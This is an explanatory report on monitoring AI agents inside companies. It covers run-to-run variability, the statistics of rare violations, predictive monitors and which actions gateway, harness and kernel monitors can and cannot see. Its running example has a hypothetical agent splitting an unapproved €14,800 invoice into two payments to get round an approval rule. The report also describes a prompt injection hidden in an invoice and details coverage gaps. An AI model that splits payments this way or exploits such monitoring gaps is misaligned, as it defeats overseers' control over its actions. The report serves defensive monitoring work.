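# Monitoring AI agents inside companies: detecting data leaks and broken rules when behaviour varies from run to run

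## AI agents at work inside a company, and what watching them means

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with tools such as a mailbox, a file store or a payment system. More than 80% of Fortune 500 companies now use active agents, according to Microsoft figures reported by Fortune and cited by People Matters. Monitoring an agent means examining its actions and flagging those that leak data or break a company rule, which either a person or a program can do. This is hard because an agent's behaviour varies by chance, so the same request can end well on one run and badly on the next. Agents also take more and more steps without a person watching, and most companies that use them did not build the model and cannot look inside it.

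### The agent loop

The model only turns text into more text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex splits the work between the two, and agents that do office work run on the same loop.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The server that hosts the model converts this text into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new tokens one after another. The output is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments (the address and body of an email, say). If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the lengthened prompt back to the model. This repeats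 until an output contains no tool call. Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. A run is one such execution from request to end, and its trace is the record of its inputs, messages, tool calls and results.

A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a conversation grows past a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, one of which is encrypted. Someone reading the trace can see what the user told the model at the start, but may not be able to tell how much of that the shorter list kept.

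Suppose a company gives an agent its accounts payable, the work of paying suppliers. The agent does 1,000 runs a day. It reads invoices and supplier records, answers email and makes payments. It must follow two rules: bank details and staff records stay inside the finance department, and a person must approve any invoice above €10,000 before payment.

Most runs are uneventful. For example, a cleaning firm emails an invoice for €2,340. The model's first tool call opens the attachment, and the harness returns the text. The second fetches the supplier's record, where the account number matches the one on the invoice. The third makes the payment, and the fourth emails the firm the date of the transfer. The model then writes a closing message and the run ends.

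### A leak and a broken rule

On another run, a project manager in marketing asks why a freelance photographer hasn't been paid. The agent fetches the photographer's record and finds that the bank returned the last transfer. It replies that the payment failed and quotes the account number on file for checking. This reply is a data leak because it gives bank details to someone outside the finance department, even though it is accurate and helpful and never leaves the company's mail server. A data leak occurs when data reaches a person, system or store that the company's rules do not allow for that purpose.

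On a third run, an invoice for €14,800 falls due the same day. The agent asks for approval, receives an automatic reply that the approver is away until Monday, and makes two payments of €7,400. No data leaks, but the limit applies to the whole invoice, which nobody approved. The agent has therefore committed a rule violation, which is an action or sequence of actions that breaks a company procedure, whether or not data leaks.

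The photographer's case also breaks a rule in the everyday sense, but this report keeps the terms apart because a monitor needs different evidence for each. A monitor can recognise the leak from the text of one email and the recipient's department. Catching the split payment requires connecting two transfers with one invoice and finding that no approval came before them.

Both cases are accidents, but an outsider can cause either deliberately. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, the attacker might add a line to an invoice asking for the full supplier list by return email. The model receives that line in the same prompt as the company's own instructions and may act on it. The resulting email can look just like an accidental leak, so a monitor can flag it without identifying the cause, but whoever repairs the fault will need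 to know the cause.

A monitor can check a tool call before it runs or review it afterwards. If the harness holds the call until the monitor has checked it, the check may stop the email or the payment. However, this delays every call that the monitor checks, and the monitor has to judge the call before the trace is complete, when the first €7,400 could pass for an ordinary part-payment. A later review can use the whole trace, but by then the money has gone. Computer scientists call the general technique runtime verification, in which a program compares another program's execution with formally stated rules. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) explains that some versions also try to predict a violation before it happens.

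### Why the same request leads to different actions

If the project manager asks the same question a day later, the reply may leave out the account number. Overnight, a colleague may have corrected the photographer's record, a search may have started returning its results in a different order, or the developer may have updated the model. Each of these changes the prompt or the model, so it can change the next tool call. But the agent's behaviour would vary even if all of this stayed the same.

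One cause of variation between runs is sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

Setting a random seed, a number that makes a random-number generator repeat the same sequence, can reduce this variation but does not guarantee identical answers. In a small demonstration in Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, three identical requests to the model GPT-4o, all with the seed 42, produced two matching stories about the origin of the universe and a third that diverged in its third sentence. Those answers were at most 50 tokens long, and Microsoft warns that longer ones generally vary more. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs from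 a seed, partly because the company changes its own configuration, which it estimates elsewhere happens perhaps a few times a year. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed option, though the evidence is a customer's report rather than an announcement. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that the older interface marks the setting as deprecated and that the newer one, which Codex uses, does not have it.

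An AI model's output can vary from run to run even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why. Computers round as they add, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers. This shifts the probabilities slightly, so when two tokens are nearly tied, the software can pick a different one.

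The Lab sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the Lab rewrote the server's routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. The fix also has to run on the server, which a company that rents its model over the internet does not control.

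Each output an agent produces becomes part of its next prompt, so a small difference early on can change the rest of the run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, with about 31 tool calls per run. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, after which the agents pursued different solutions. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread of scores. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. These are success rates for open models on programming tasks, so they don't directly measure leaks. They do show that a single run is a poor guide to the next one. Probability theory is needed to work out how poor a guide it is for rare events.

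In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured what varies when an agent repeats a task. Six models each did 19 office-type tasks, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, ten times, for 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the model. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. For example, if one run reads an invoice, looks up the supplier, pays and sends an email, and another does the same but skips the email, they score 0.75. The average score was 0.87. The arguments of the calls overlapped less, at 0.69, and at only 0.52 for vague requests. The final messages matched word for word in under 5% of comparisons.

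Yagubyan found no link between varying tool-call arguments and failed tasks, and judged the variation benign. Since 60% of divergences begin in the first two tool calls, Yagubyan suggested that a monitor compare only those with a reference run. For leaks this advice looks wrong. An agent that quotes the photographer's account number and one that leaves it out both fetch the record and then send the email. Only the body of the email, which is an argument, differs. Yagubyan scored runs on whether the agent had done the task, so an email with a surplus bank number could pass. Comparing only the first two calls could also miss the payment that breaks the approval rule, because it comes near the end of a run. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may vary less.

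### Security software for human staff

Companies already use software to watch how their employees handle data. Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data by pattern, label or match with a known document, and blocks or reports its movement. A DLP rule for bank details might search outgoing mail for the format of an international account number, which is two letters for the country, two check digits and then the account. DLP typically catches an employee who mails a customer list to a private address. A behaviour baseline records what is normal for each user account, such as working hours and the number of files opened, so that the software can flag departures from it. Security teams use baselines to detect the use of stolen passwords and to find staff who copy files before they resign.

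An agent undermines the assumptions behind both. People who take data out mostly forward or copy it unchanged, so pattern matching can find it. A language model rewrites whatever it handles, and a reply that describes the photographer's account in words, including the bank and branch, contains no number to match. The accounts-payable agent also legitimately handles account numbers in almost every run, so a DLP rule that catches the email to marketing will also flag proper emails within finance unless it checks the recipient's department. The rule can't detect the split payment, because no sensitive data moves.

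Baselines rely on users having habits and working at a human pace. A clerk who opened 1,000 supplier records in a day would stand out, but the agent routinely opens that many, and one improper look-up among them doesn't show up in the daily total. If the agent works through an employee's account, the baseline combines the activity of both.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told Fortune, as People Matters reports, that companies' systems rely on friction to deter overly curious people, and that "agents don't get frustrated or tired". Zenity sells protection for agents, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but his point is plausible. A salary file that everyone has permission to open is fairly safe from colleagues if it is nine folders deep, but an agent with a search tool can find it in one call.

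### Longer tasks, fewer people watching

The best-known measure of how much agents can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's researchers estimate how long an expert needs for each task, fit a logistic curve to the agent's results against those times, and find where the curve crosses 50% (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relaying reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks of about one human working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

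METR has been wary of figures this large. Before the November update, its chart carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January took eight hours or more. The update added much longer ones, but Kinniment and colleagues still write in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tasks also lean towards software and research. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) puts horizons for work that involves reading a computer screen at 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model that can do a week's programming cannot be assumed to manage a week's bookkeeping. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement, which arguably includes deciding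 whether a colleague in marketing should see an account number.

Figures from actual work show the same trend as METR's. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. It also reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. When an agent works alone for hours instead of having a clerk confirm each step, the clerk may see nothing until the closing message, after the agent has sent emails and made payments.

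### Deployer and developer

The company in the example is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Like most deployers, it did not build the model. The organisation that trained the model is the developer. This division limits the evidence a monitor can use, because the deployer cannot inspect the model's internals, which are the numerical weights and the calculations that lead to each token. The deployer often does not get the model's full reasoning either. In Bolin's example, the server returns the text that the model generates before a tool call as a short summary and an encrypted block, which the server can decrypt. The deployer also does not control updates, so the agent that pays its invoices in autumn may differ slightly from the one it tested in spring. How much access and control a vendor gives the deployer, and what the law requires of the deployer, depend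 on contracts and jurisdictions.

Ferrando starts from much the same facts and argues that formal proof before deployment is impractical for language models, and that a monitor should instead check their observable behaviour against rules while they run. The paper sets out a vision and reports no experiments, so it does not show how well such monitors work. For the accounts-payable company, observable behaviour means the traces, if the harness keeps them, and the records of the company's own systems: the mail server's log, the history of who opened which supplier record, and the bank statement.

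## What probability theory says about catching rare violations

A company that has its agent's traces still has to decide how many to examine and how much to conclude from finding no violations. Both depend on how rare violations are. Let p be the probability that a run contains a violation, meaning here a data leak or a broken rule. Suppose p is 0.2% for the accounts-payable agent, or one run in 500.

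Before launch, the company tests the agent on 50 invoices. Each run has a 0.998 probability of being free of violations. If the runs are independent, all 50 are violation-free with probability 0.998^50, or 90.5%, so the test has only a 9.5% chance of turning up a violation. After launch, the agent does 1,000 runs a day and commits two violations a day on average, and only about one day in seven passes without any.

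### How many clean runs are enough

Fifty clean runs are weak evidence, but they do put an upper limit on p, the probability of a violation in a single run. If p were 5.8%, 50 runs in a row would be clean only 5% of the time. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 5.8%, which still allows for about 58 violations a day at 1,000 runs a day.

The same reasoning works for any number of runs n. If all n runs are clean, the highest p that the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this value is almost exactly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To put p below 0.2% with 95% confidence, the company needs 3/0.002, or about 1,500, clean runs. If one violation occurs, it needs about 2,400 runs in total with no second violation.

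An agent has to be much better than the limit to pass such a test reliably. An agent exactly at the limit, with p = 0.2%, gets through 1,500 runs without a violation only 5% of the time. Even an agent with p = 0.02%, or one violation in 5,000 runs on average, would fail about a quarter of the time.

Published tests of agents are usually too small to measure violation rates this low. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 26 airline customer-service tasks. They used a language model to check the traces for violations such as an unauthorised booking change or a wrong refund. With 130 runs per model, even a model with no violations would only have shown that its p is below about 2.3%. They found far fewer violations in recent models, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. In March 2026 the project's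 dashboard, Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, listed 13 agents, whose share of tasks without a violation ranged from 67% to 99%. Even a 99% score means a violation rate of 1%, which is five times the rate in the example and would mean ten violations a day.

### Repeating the same task

A company also wants to know whether an agent that handles a task correctly once will do so every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that all of k repeated runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent complies with the rules on 95% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that eight runs all comply is 0.95^8, or about 66%. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, but not an accounts department making payments, because a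 later correct payment doesn't undo earlier wrong ones.

To estimate pass^k for a task, a tester runs the task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. This equals C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, with three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5.

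In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants to do something like return a lamp or change a flight. The agent has a set of tools and a written policy, and the test checks whether the final database matches the one correct outcome. The best agent in 2024, built on GPT-4o, succeeded on just over 60% of retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on the same task in all eight of eight runs, was below 25%.

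*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gives newer figures for a successor test, τ²-bench, based on running an agent built on GPT 5.4 four times on each task. The last column below shows what pass^4 would have been if every task had been equally hard.

| Domain | Success on one run | Success on all four | All four, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 46% | 17% |
| Retail | 80% | 60% | 41% |
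| Telecom | 38% | 19% | 2% |

The agent is less reliable than its single-run scores suggest, but far more reliable than it would be if every run had the same independent chance of success. This is because it almost always succeeds on some tasks and almost always fails on others. Using a single probability p for the whole workload obscures this difference between tasks.

These rates measure success, which is different from compliance. A run can fail because the agent left the job unfinished without breaking any rule, and it can succeed even though the agent broke one. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could return an item without first getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires, and still end with the correct database. Kang and colleagues come closer to measuring compliance by using a subset of tasks in which the agent has to avoid making a forbidden change. On the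 43 telecom tasks in this subset, the agent succeeded in 72% of runs, but it succeeded all four times on only 44% of the tasks.

Scores have fallen again on harder tests. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave agents banking requests that they could resolve only by searching about 700 internal documents. The best agent succeeded on about 25.5% of tasks in a single run, and reliability fell sharply over repeated runs. By December 2026 the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%, but the page doesn't include pass^k.

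Few repeated-run results exist for the newest models, and those that do may come from tasks quite unlike office work. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) gave agents 18 circuit-design tasks and ran each task twice. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both runs on 33% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra did so on 28% or 39%, depending on whether it was told what the circuit should do.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company installs a monitor that flags 90% of real violations (its recall) and 1% of harmless runs (its false-positive rate). On an average day, it flags 1.8 of the two violations and about ten of the 998 harmless runs. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are real violations, is therefore 1.8 out of 11.8, or about 15%.

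With violation rate p, recall r and false-positive rate f, precision is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). It reaches one half when f is about rp, which is 0.18% in this example. For most alarms to be real, the false-positive rate therefore has to be about as low as the violation rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision rises to about 64%.

Some measured false-positive rates are well above that. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for coding agents that runs each command in an isolated copy of the file system and lets the command take effect only if it breaks no rule. The monitor caught every attack of the kinds it can trace, with false-positive rates of 2.3% on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. The table applies these figures to the accounts-payable agent's 1,000 daily runs.

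| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, strict | 90% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 64% |
| Assumed, ordinary | 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 10.0 | 15% |
| Sistla and colleagues, first benchmark | 100% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 23.0 | 8% |
| Sistla and colleagues, second benchmark | 100% | 5.0% | 2.0 | 49.9 | 4% |

The same monitor might do better or worse in a finance department, where agents handle invoices rather than shell commands. But benchmark results can mislead a buyer because a monitor's precision depends on how common violations are. The first benchmark contained 199 attacks and 218 harmless runs. With that mix, a monitor with 100% recall and a 2.3% false-positive rate has a precision of about 98%, but its precision falls to 8% when only one run in 500 is a violation.

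False alarms take up reviewers' time. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, 11.8 alarms a day take about two hours, and the 52 in the bottom row take almost nine. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 25 of 26 alarms may also start to dismiss them without reading them.

The company could pass the alarms to a second check, perhaps another language model, before a person sees them. If the second check keeps 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones, the reviewer gets 2.6 alarms a day and precision rises to 62%, but recall falls to 81%. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both tend to misclassify the same sort of email.

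### Auditing a random sample

A reviewer can also read a random 5% of runs, flagged or not, which is 50 a day. This finds any single violation 5% of the time. If the same fault recurs in ten runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Random audits are therefore much better at detecting recurring faults than isolated leaks.

Random audits also reveal violations that the monitor missed, which a company never sees if it reviews only flagged runs. A random sample includes missed violations in proportion to how often they occur, but finding them takes time. With 90% recall, the monitor misses one violation every five days, and a 5% audit finds one of these about every 100 days.

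To measure recall sooner, the company can plant violations, for example by adding leaks to traces before giving them to the monitor. If the monitor flags 45 out of 50, its recall on such cases is probably between 78% and 97%. Real violations may be harder to spot, because people can only plant the kinds they have thought of.

Audited runs also count towards the rule of three. At 50 a day, the company reaches 1,500 after 30 days. If the reviewer reliably recognises violations and has found none by then, the company has evidence that p is below 0.2%.

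### Noticing that the agent has changed

The calculations above treat p as constant, but the developer may update the model at any time. If an update triples p to 0.6%, the agent commits six violations a day instead of two. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the average number of alarms rises from about 11.8 to 15.3 a day.

No one would notice this from a single day's figures. For counts of rare, independent events, the standard deviation, which measures their typical distance from the average, is about the square root of that average. Here it is 3.4, so 15 alarms in a day would have been unremarkable before the update too. Over several days, the expected excess grows in proportion to the number of days, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. The expected excess passes three standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance, on about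 the ninth day. By then the agent has committed 54 violations instead of 18, and there is still only about an even chance that the actual count has crossed the threshold, because it may fall on either side of its average.

A lower false-positive rate would help a great deal. At 0.1%, the average rises from 2.8 to 6.4 alarms a day, and the expected excess passes three standard deviations in two days.

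The nine-day calculation also assumes that the company knows when the update happened and starts counting then. The usual tool when it doesn't know is a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which comes from industrial quality control. It keeps a running total S. Each day the company adds the number of alarms, x, and subtracts a reference value, k, that lies between the old average and the one it wants to detect. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

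S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x − k)

For averages of 11.8 alarms a day before the update and 15.3 after it, the best reference value is about 13.5. Four days with 16, 12, 18 and 15 alarms would take the total from 0 to 2.5, 1.0, 5.5 and 7.0. While p stays at 0.2%, an average day subtracts 1.7 and the total keeps returning to zero. After the update, an average day adds 1.8, so the total climbs until it crosses the company's limit. By a standard approximation, a limit of 17 gives a false signal less than once a year and detects the tripling of p after about ten days. A lower limit would detect it sooner but raise more false signals. If the number of runs varies, for example with month-end invoices, the company has to scale the reference value to match.

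A quicker way to look for a change is to repeat a fixed set of test tasks whenever the developer announces an update. Rabanser and colleagues recommend such regular re-testing because an agent's reliability may decline unnoticed. Before blaming the update for a different score, a tester needs to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measures this by running an unchanged agent repeatedly. The test set also has to be large. With 1,500 runs, the company would expect three violations before the update and nine after it, which is enough to tell the two apart. With 50 runs, it would most likely see none either time.

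### Predicting a violation before it happens

An alarm that comes after a payment can't stop it, so some researchers try to estimate during a run how likely the run is to end badly. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others. Those probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the run got there.

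To build one for the accounts-payable agent, the company would first choose a few yes-or-no facts about a run: whether the invoice is above €10,000, whether someone has approved it, whether the approver is away, and whether the agent has paid. Each combination of answers is a state. A state is forbidden if the agent has paid a large invoice that nobody approved.

Next, the company counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in past traces. Suppose it has 1,500 traces, of which 200 involve invoices above €10,000. The agent asked for approval in all 200. The approver answered 180 times and was away 20 times. When the approver was away, the agent waited 17 times and paid anyway 3 times. So when the agent asks for approval, the chance that the run will end in a violation is 3 in 200, or 1.5%. Once the automatic reply comes back, the chance rises to 3 in 20, or 15%.

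In the last step, during a live run, the monitor looks up the chance that the run will stay out of the forbidden state after each action, and intervenes if that chance is below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, it would let the request for approval pass and step in when the automatic reply arrives, before the first €7,400 has left the account.

This method is unreliable when counts are small. If the agent had waited all 20 times, the estimated chance of a violation based on the counts alone would be zero, even though 20 clean cases prove little. ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every move that is possible in principle. The estimate would then be 1 in 22, or 4.5%, which is safer than zero but still a guess.

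Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated household robot controlled by the model GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, the robot did something unsafe in 40.6% of runs, such as leaving the stove on unattended, and completed its task in 59.4%. When the monitor halted every run whose chance of staying safe fell below 90%, unsafe runs dropped to 2.6%, but the robot completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When the monitor instead added a warning to the model's prompt and let it continue, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 47.7% of its tasks.

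The ProbGuard paper also tests its monitor on driving software that does not use a language model. With the threshold at 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. At 50% it raised false alarms on 75% of safe drives, and at 70% on all of them.

The household results are impressive for a task on which two runs in five go wrong, but they are weaker evidence about a task on which one run in 500 does. The strict setting reduced the number of tasks the robot completed by more than four-fifths, and a similar reduction in accounts payable would mean stopping hundreds of proper payments for every improper one. The warning looks more promising for an office, since a needless one only wastes some time, but it works only if the model acts on it.

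Rare violations also take far more data. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 traces, but they calculate that in the household tests it would take between 530 and about 100,000 traces to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated probability is within ten percentage points of the true one. That margin is fifty times the violation rate in the accounts-payable example.

The choice of states matters just as much. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can be inaccurate if the states leave out something relevant, and that their guarantee does not cover this error. For example, a chain whose states leave out the text of emails would miss the photographer's leak. The method is therefore better suited to checking procedures with clear steps, such as approvals, than to detecting leaks in free text.

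ProbGuard's chain also stays fixed once the monitor is in use, so its risk estimates may be wrong after a model update. Suppose the updated agent pays without approval in 10 of 20 cases where the approver is away. The monitor would still estimate the risk at 15%, and with a threshold of 80% rather than 90% it would let all of those runs continue.

### When runs are not independent or alike

The calculations above mostly assume that runs are independent and have the same p, but neither assumption holds in a real company. Runs share a model, a set of instructions and the same supplier records, so one error in a record can cause a whole batch of violations. Suppose that violations come in batches of ten, with one batch every five days on average. The average is still two a day, but about four days in five have none, so a week without violations means little. The alarm counts also vary more,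 so after p triples, the expected excess takes about nineteen days to pass three standard deviations, instead of nine.

Deliberate attacks fit the probability model even less well. An attacker may try many versions of a line of text until one makes the agent send out the supplier list, and will then use that version again. A p measured on ordinary invoices doesn't predict how often such attacks will succeed.

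Differences between tasks matter most for testing. Suppose the agent breaks the rule only when an invoice is above €10,000 and the approver is away. If this happens in 2% of runs, and the agent breaks the rule in one in ten of those, p is still 0.2% overall. But a test on 1,500 cleaning bills and stationery orders, all under €10,000, would never find a violation, and it would not show how the agent handles large invoices when the approver is away. The rule of three holds only if the test runs are a random sample of the agent's real work.

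But the same concentration makes the fault easy to find if testers suspect where it is. If the company tests only large invoices with an absent approver, 29 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. So it makes sense to run most tests in situations where a rule is hardest to follow, and to keep a random sample for faults nobody has thought of.

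## Measurements of what a monitor can see from where it sits

A monitor's recall depends first on which actions appear in the records it receives. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the violations in its records, but 20% of all violations happen in actions that those records omit. Its recall over all violations is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Planted violations wouldn't reveal this shortfall, because the company adds them to traces that the monitor already receives.

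A monitor's records leave out different things depending on where it sits. The main places are a gateway between the agent and its tools, the harness, the operating system of the machine running the harness, and the logs of the application the agent acts on.

### One payment in four records

When the accounts-payable agent pays the cleaning firm its €2,340, the four records might look like this:

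| Position | Record of the payment |
|---|---|
| Gateway | 10:42:07, tool "make payment", supplier 4417, €2,340, account ending 0192, allowed |
| Harness | Run 318: invoice text, supplier's record, then "make payment" with the same details, result "sent" |
| Operating system | 10:42:07, process 8123 connected to 10.0.4.12 and sent 1,914 bytes |
| Payment system | 10:42:08, payment 55102, €2,340 to account ending 0192, entered by m.keller |

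A gateway is a program that receives tool requests from the harness and either passes them on or refuses them. Its record has the full content of the payment request but not the reason for it. The gateway may have passed on the invoice a few seconds earlier, but someone has to connect the two requests, and the agent's standing instructions never go through the gateway. The record identifies the agent only by the credential the harness presents, which several agents may share.

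The trace, which is the harness's record, is the best evidence of the agent's purpose because it shows the invoice, the supplier's record and the payment in order, and a reviewer can check that the account numbers match. However, it does not cover what happens inside a tool, so if the payment tool also emails a receipt to someone, the trace may not include that email.

The kernel, the core of an operating system, handles every file a program opens and every network connection it makes. On Linux, eBPF lets small monitoring programs run inside the kernel and record these events. The record is broad but contains little information about what the events mean. The payment request is encrypted before it leaves the machine, so the record contains no payee or amount. It also doesn't identify the run or the tool, and it mixes the agent's activity with activity from every other program on the machine.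 A company can collect such a record only where it runs the harness itself, since a vendor that hosts the agent also holds the logs.

The payment system's log is the strongest evidence that the money moved, and it includes payments that never went through a gateway. But it doesn't show the invoice, and it names m.keller, a clerk whose account the agent was using. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes the same gap at the monitoring company Datadog, where application logs could contain an agent's final call without the prompt, document or tool result that led to it. Datadog sells the product it used to fill the gap, so it has an interest in describing the problem, but this is a first-hand account of agents working in a company.

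A monitor at the gateway could therefore catch the photographer's leak if it can look up the recipient's department. It would need the harness's trace to catch the split payment, because the payment system's log contains neither the invoice nor the request for approval.

### How much each position covers

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured coverage by position. It listed 15 action paths, the routes by which a model's decision can take effect. For eight arrangements of controls, which are monitors that can also block, it worked out whether an action on each path would cross a point where a control could check it.

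| Arrangement | Paths checked by design (of 15) | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Basic gateway | 1 | Content of tool requests |
| Gateway, with direct outside connections blocked | 1 | Content of tool requests |
| The same, with all tool servers behind the gateway | 3 | Content of tool requests |
| Harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session |
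| Harness checks plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Policy program inside the harness process | 5 | Values of the arguments |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

These counts leave out a few paths whose coverage depends on how the company has connected its systems. Adding a gateway to the harness's checks gives the monitor more information about the same five paths but covers no new ones. Five other paths cross no checkpoint outside the kernel, so no combination of gateway and harness controls would cover them. A monitor in the kernel covers by far the most paths but has the least information about what an action means.

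A monitor can cover few paths and still see a large share of an agent's actions. If the accounts-payable agent makes all its payments through one tool server behind a gateway, even the basic gateway checks every payment on an ordinary day. The difference between one path and 13 matters much more for an agent that can run its own programs, because it has many more ways to act than an agent with four office tools.

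Toyoda and colleagues then tested the arrangements. Each run carried out the same 15 actions, seven of them tool calls, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. The researchers compared the sensor's record with the control's log and classed each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by some other barrier. Before each run, their software attempted a forbidden action and started the run only if the control refused the action and logged the refusal. Without this step, a control that hadn't finished starting up would have looked like one with poor coverage. A company could use the same test to find out whether its own monitor is working.

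The harness and gateway controls together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, the kernel-level product, checked seven of those eight actions, stopping one of them, but missed all seven tool calls. By these counts, all three controls together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, which supports the researchers' advice to combine controls at different layers.

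A monitor in the kernel should in principle have covered the tool calls. ActPlane missed them because its makers attached checks to only some kernel events, and none of those covered the tool calls. The 13 paths in the table are therefore the most that a kernel monitor could cover, and a buyer has to measure what a particular product does cover. A kernel monitor may also be awkward to install, as ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried.

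Most deployed products use the narrower arrangements. When Toyoda and colleagues classified existing systems, gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only product they found that checks actions in the kernel. They ran only a few of these systems and classified the rest from source code and documentation.

The evidence for the table is uneven. The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 come from analysis. The researchers drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. The actions were replayed rather than chosen by a live model, which made runs comparable. The basic gateway gave identical counts with two different harnesses, which suggests that the monitor's position mattered more than the choice of harness. But a replay can't show how often a live agent would use each path, or how its choice of path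 might vary from run to run.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the control's decision was right. A gateway that receives both payments of €7,400 and allows both has checked every action, whether or not it should have allowed them.

### Joining the records

Since no one record is enough, a company has to connect several, most dependably through a shared identifier. The harness creates a unique number at the start of a run and sends it with every tool request, and each system that handles a request writes the number in its log. A reviewer who searches for the number finds the invoice, the request for approval and both transfers together. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, specifies the identifier's format and its place in a request. The method fails at the first system that doesn't store the number, which may well be an old payment system.

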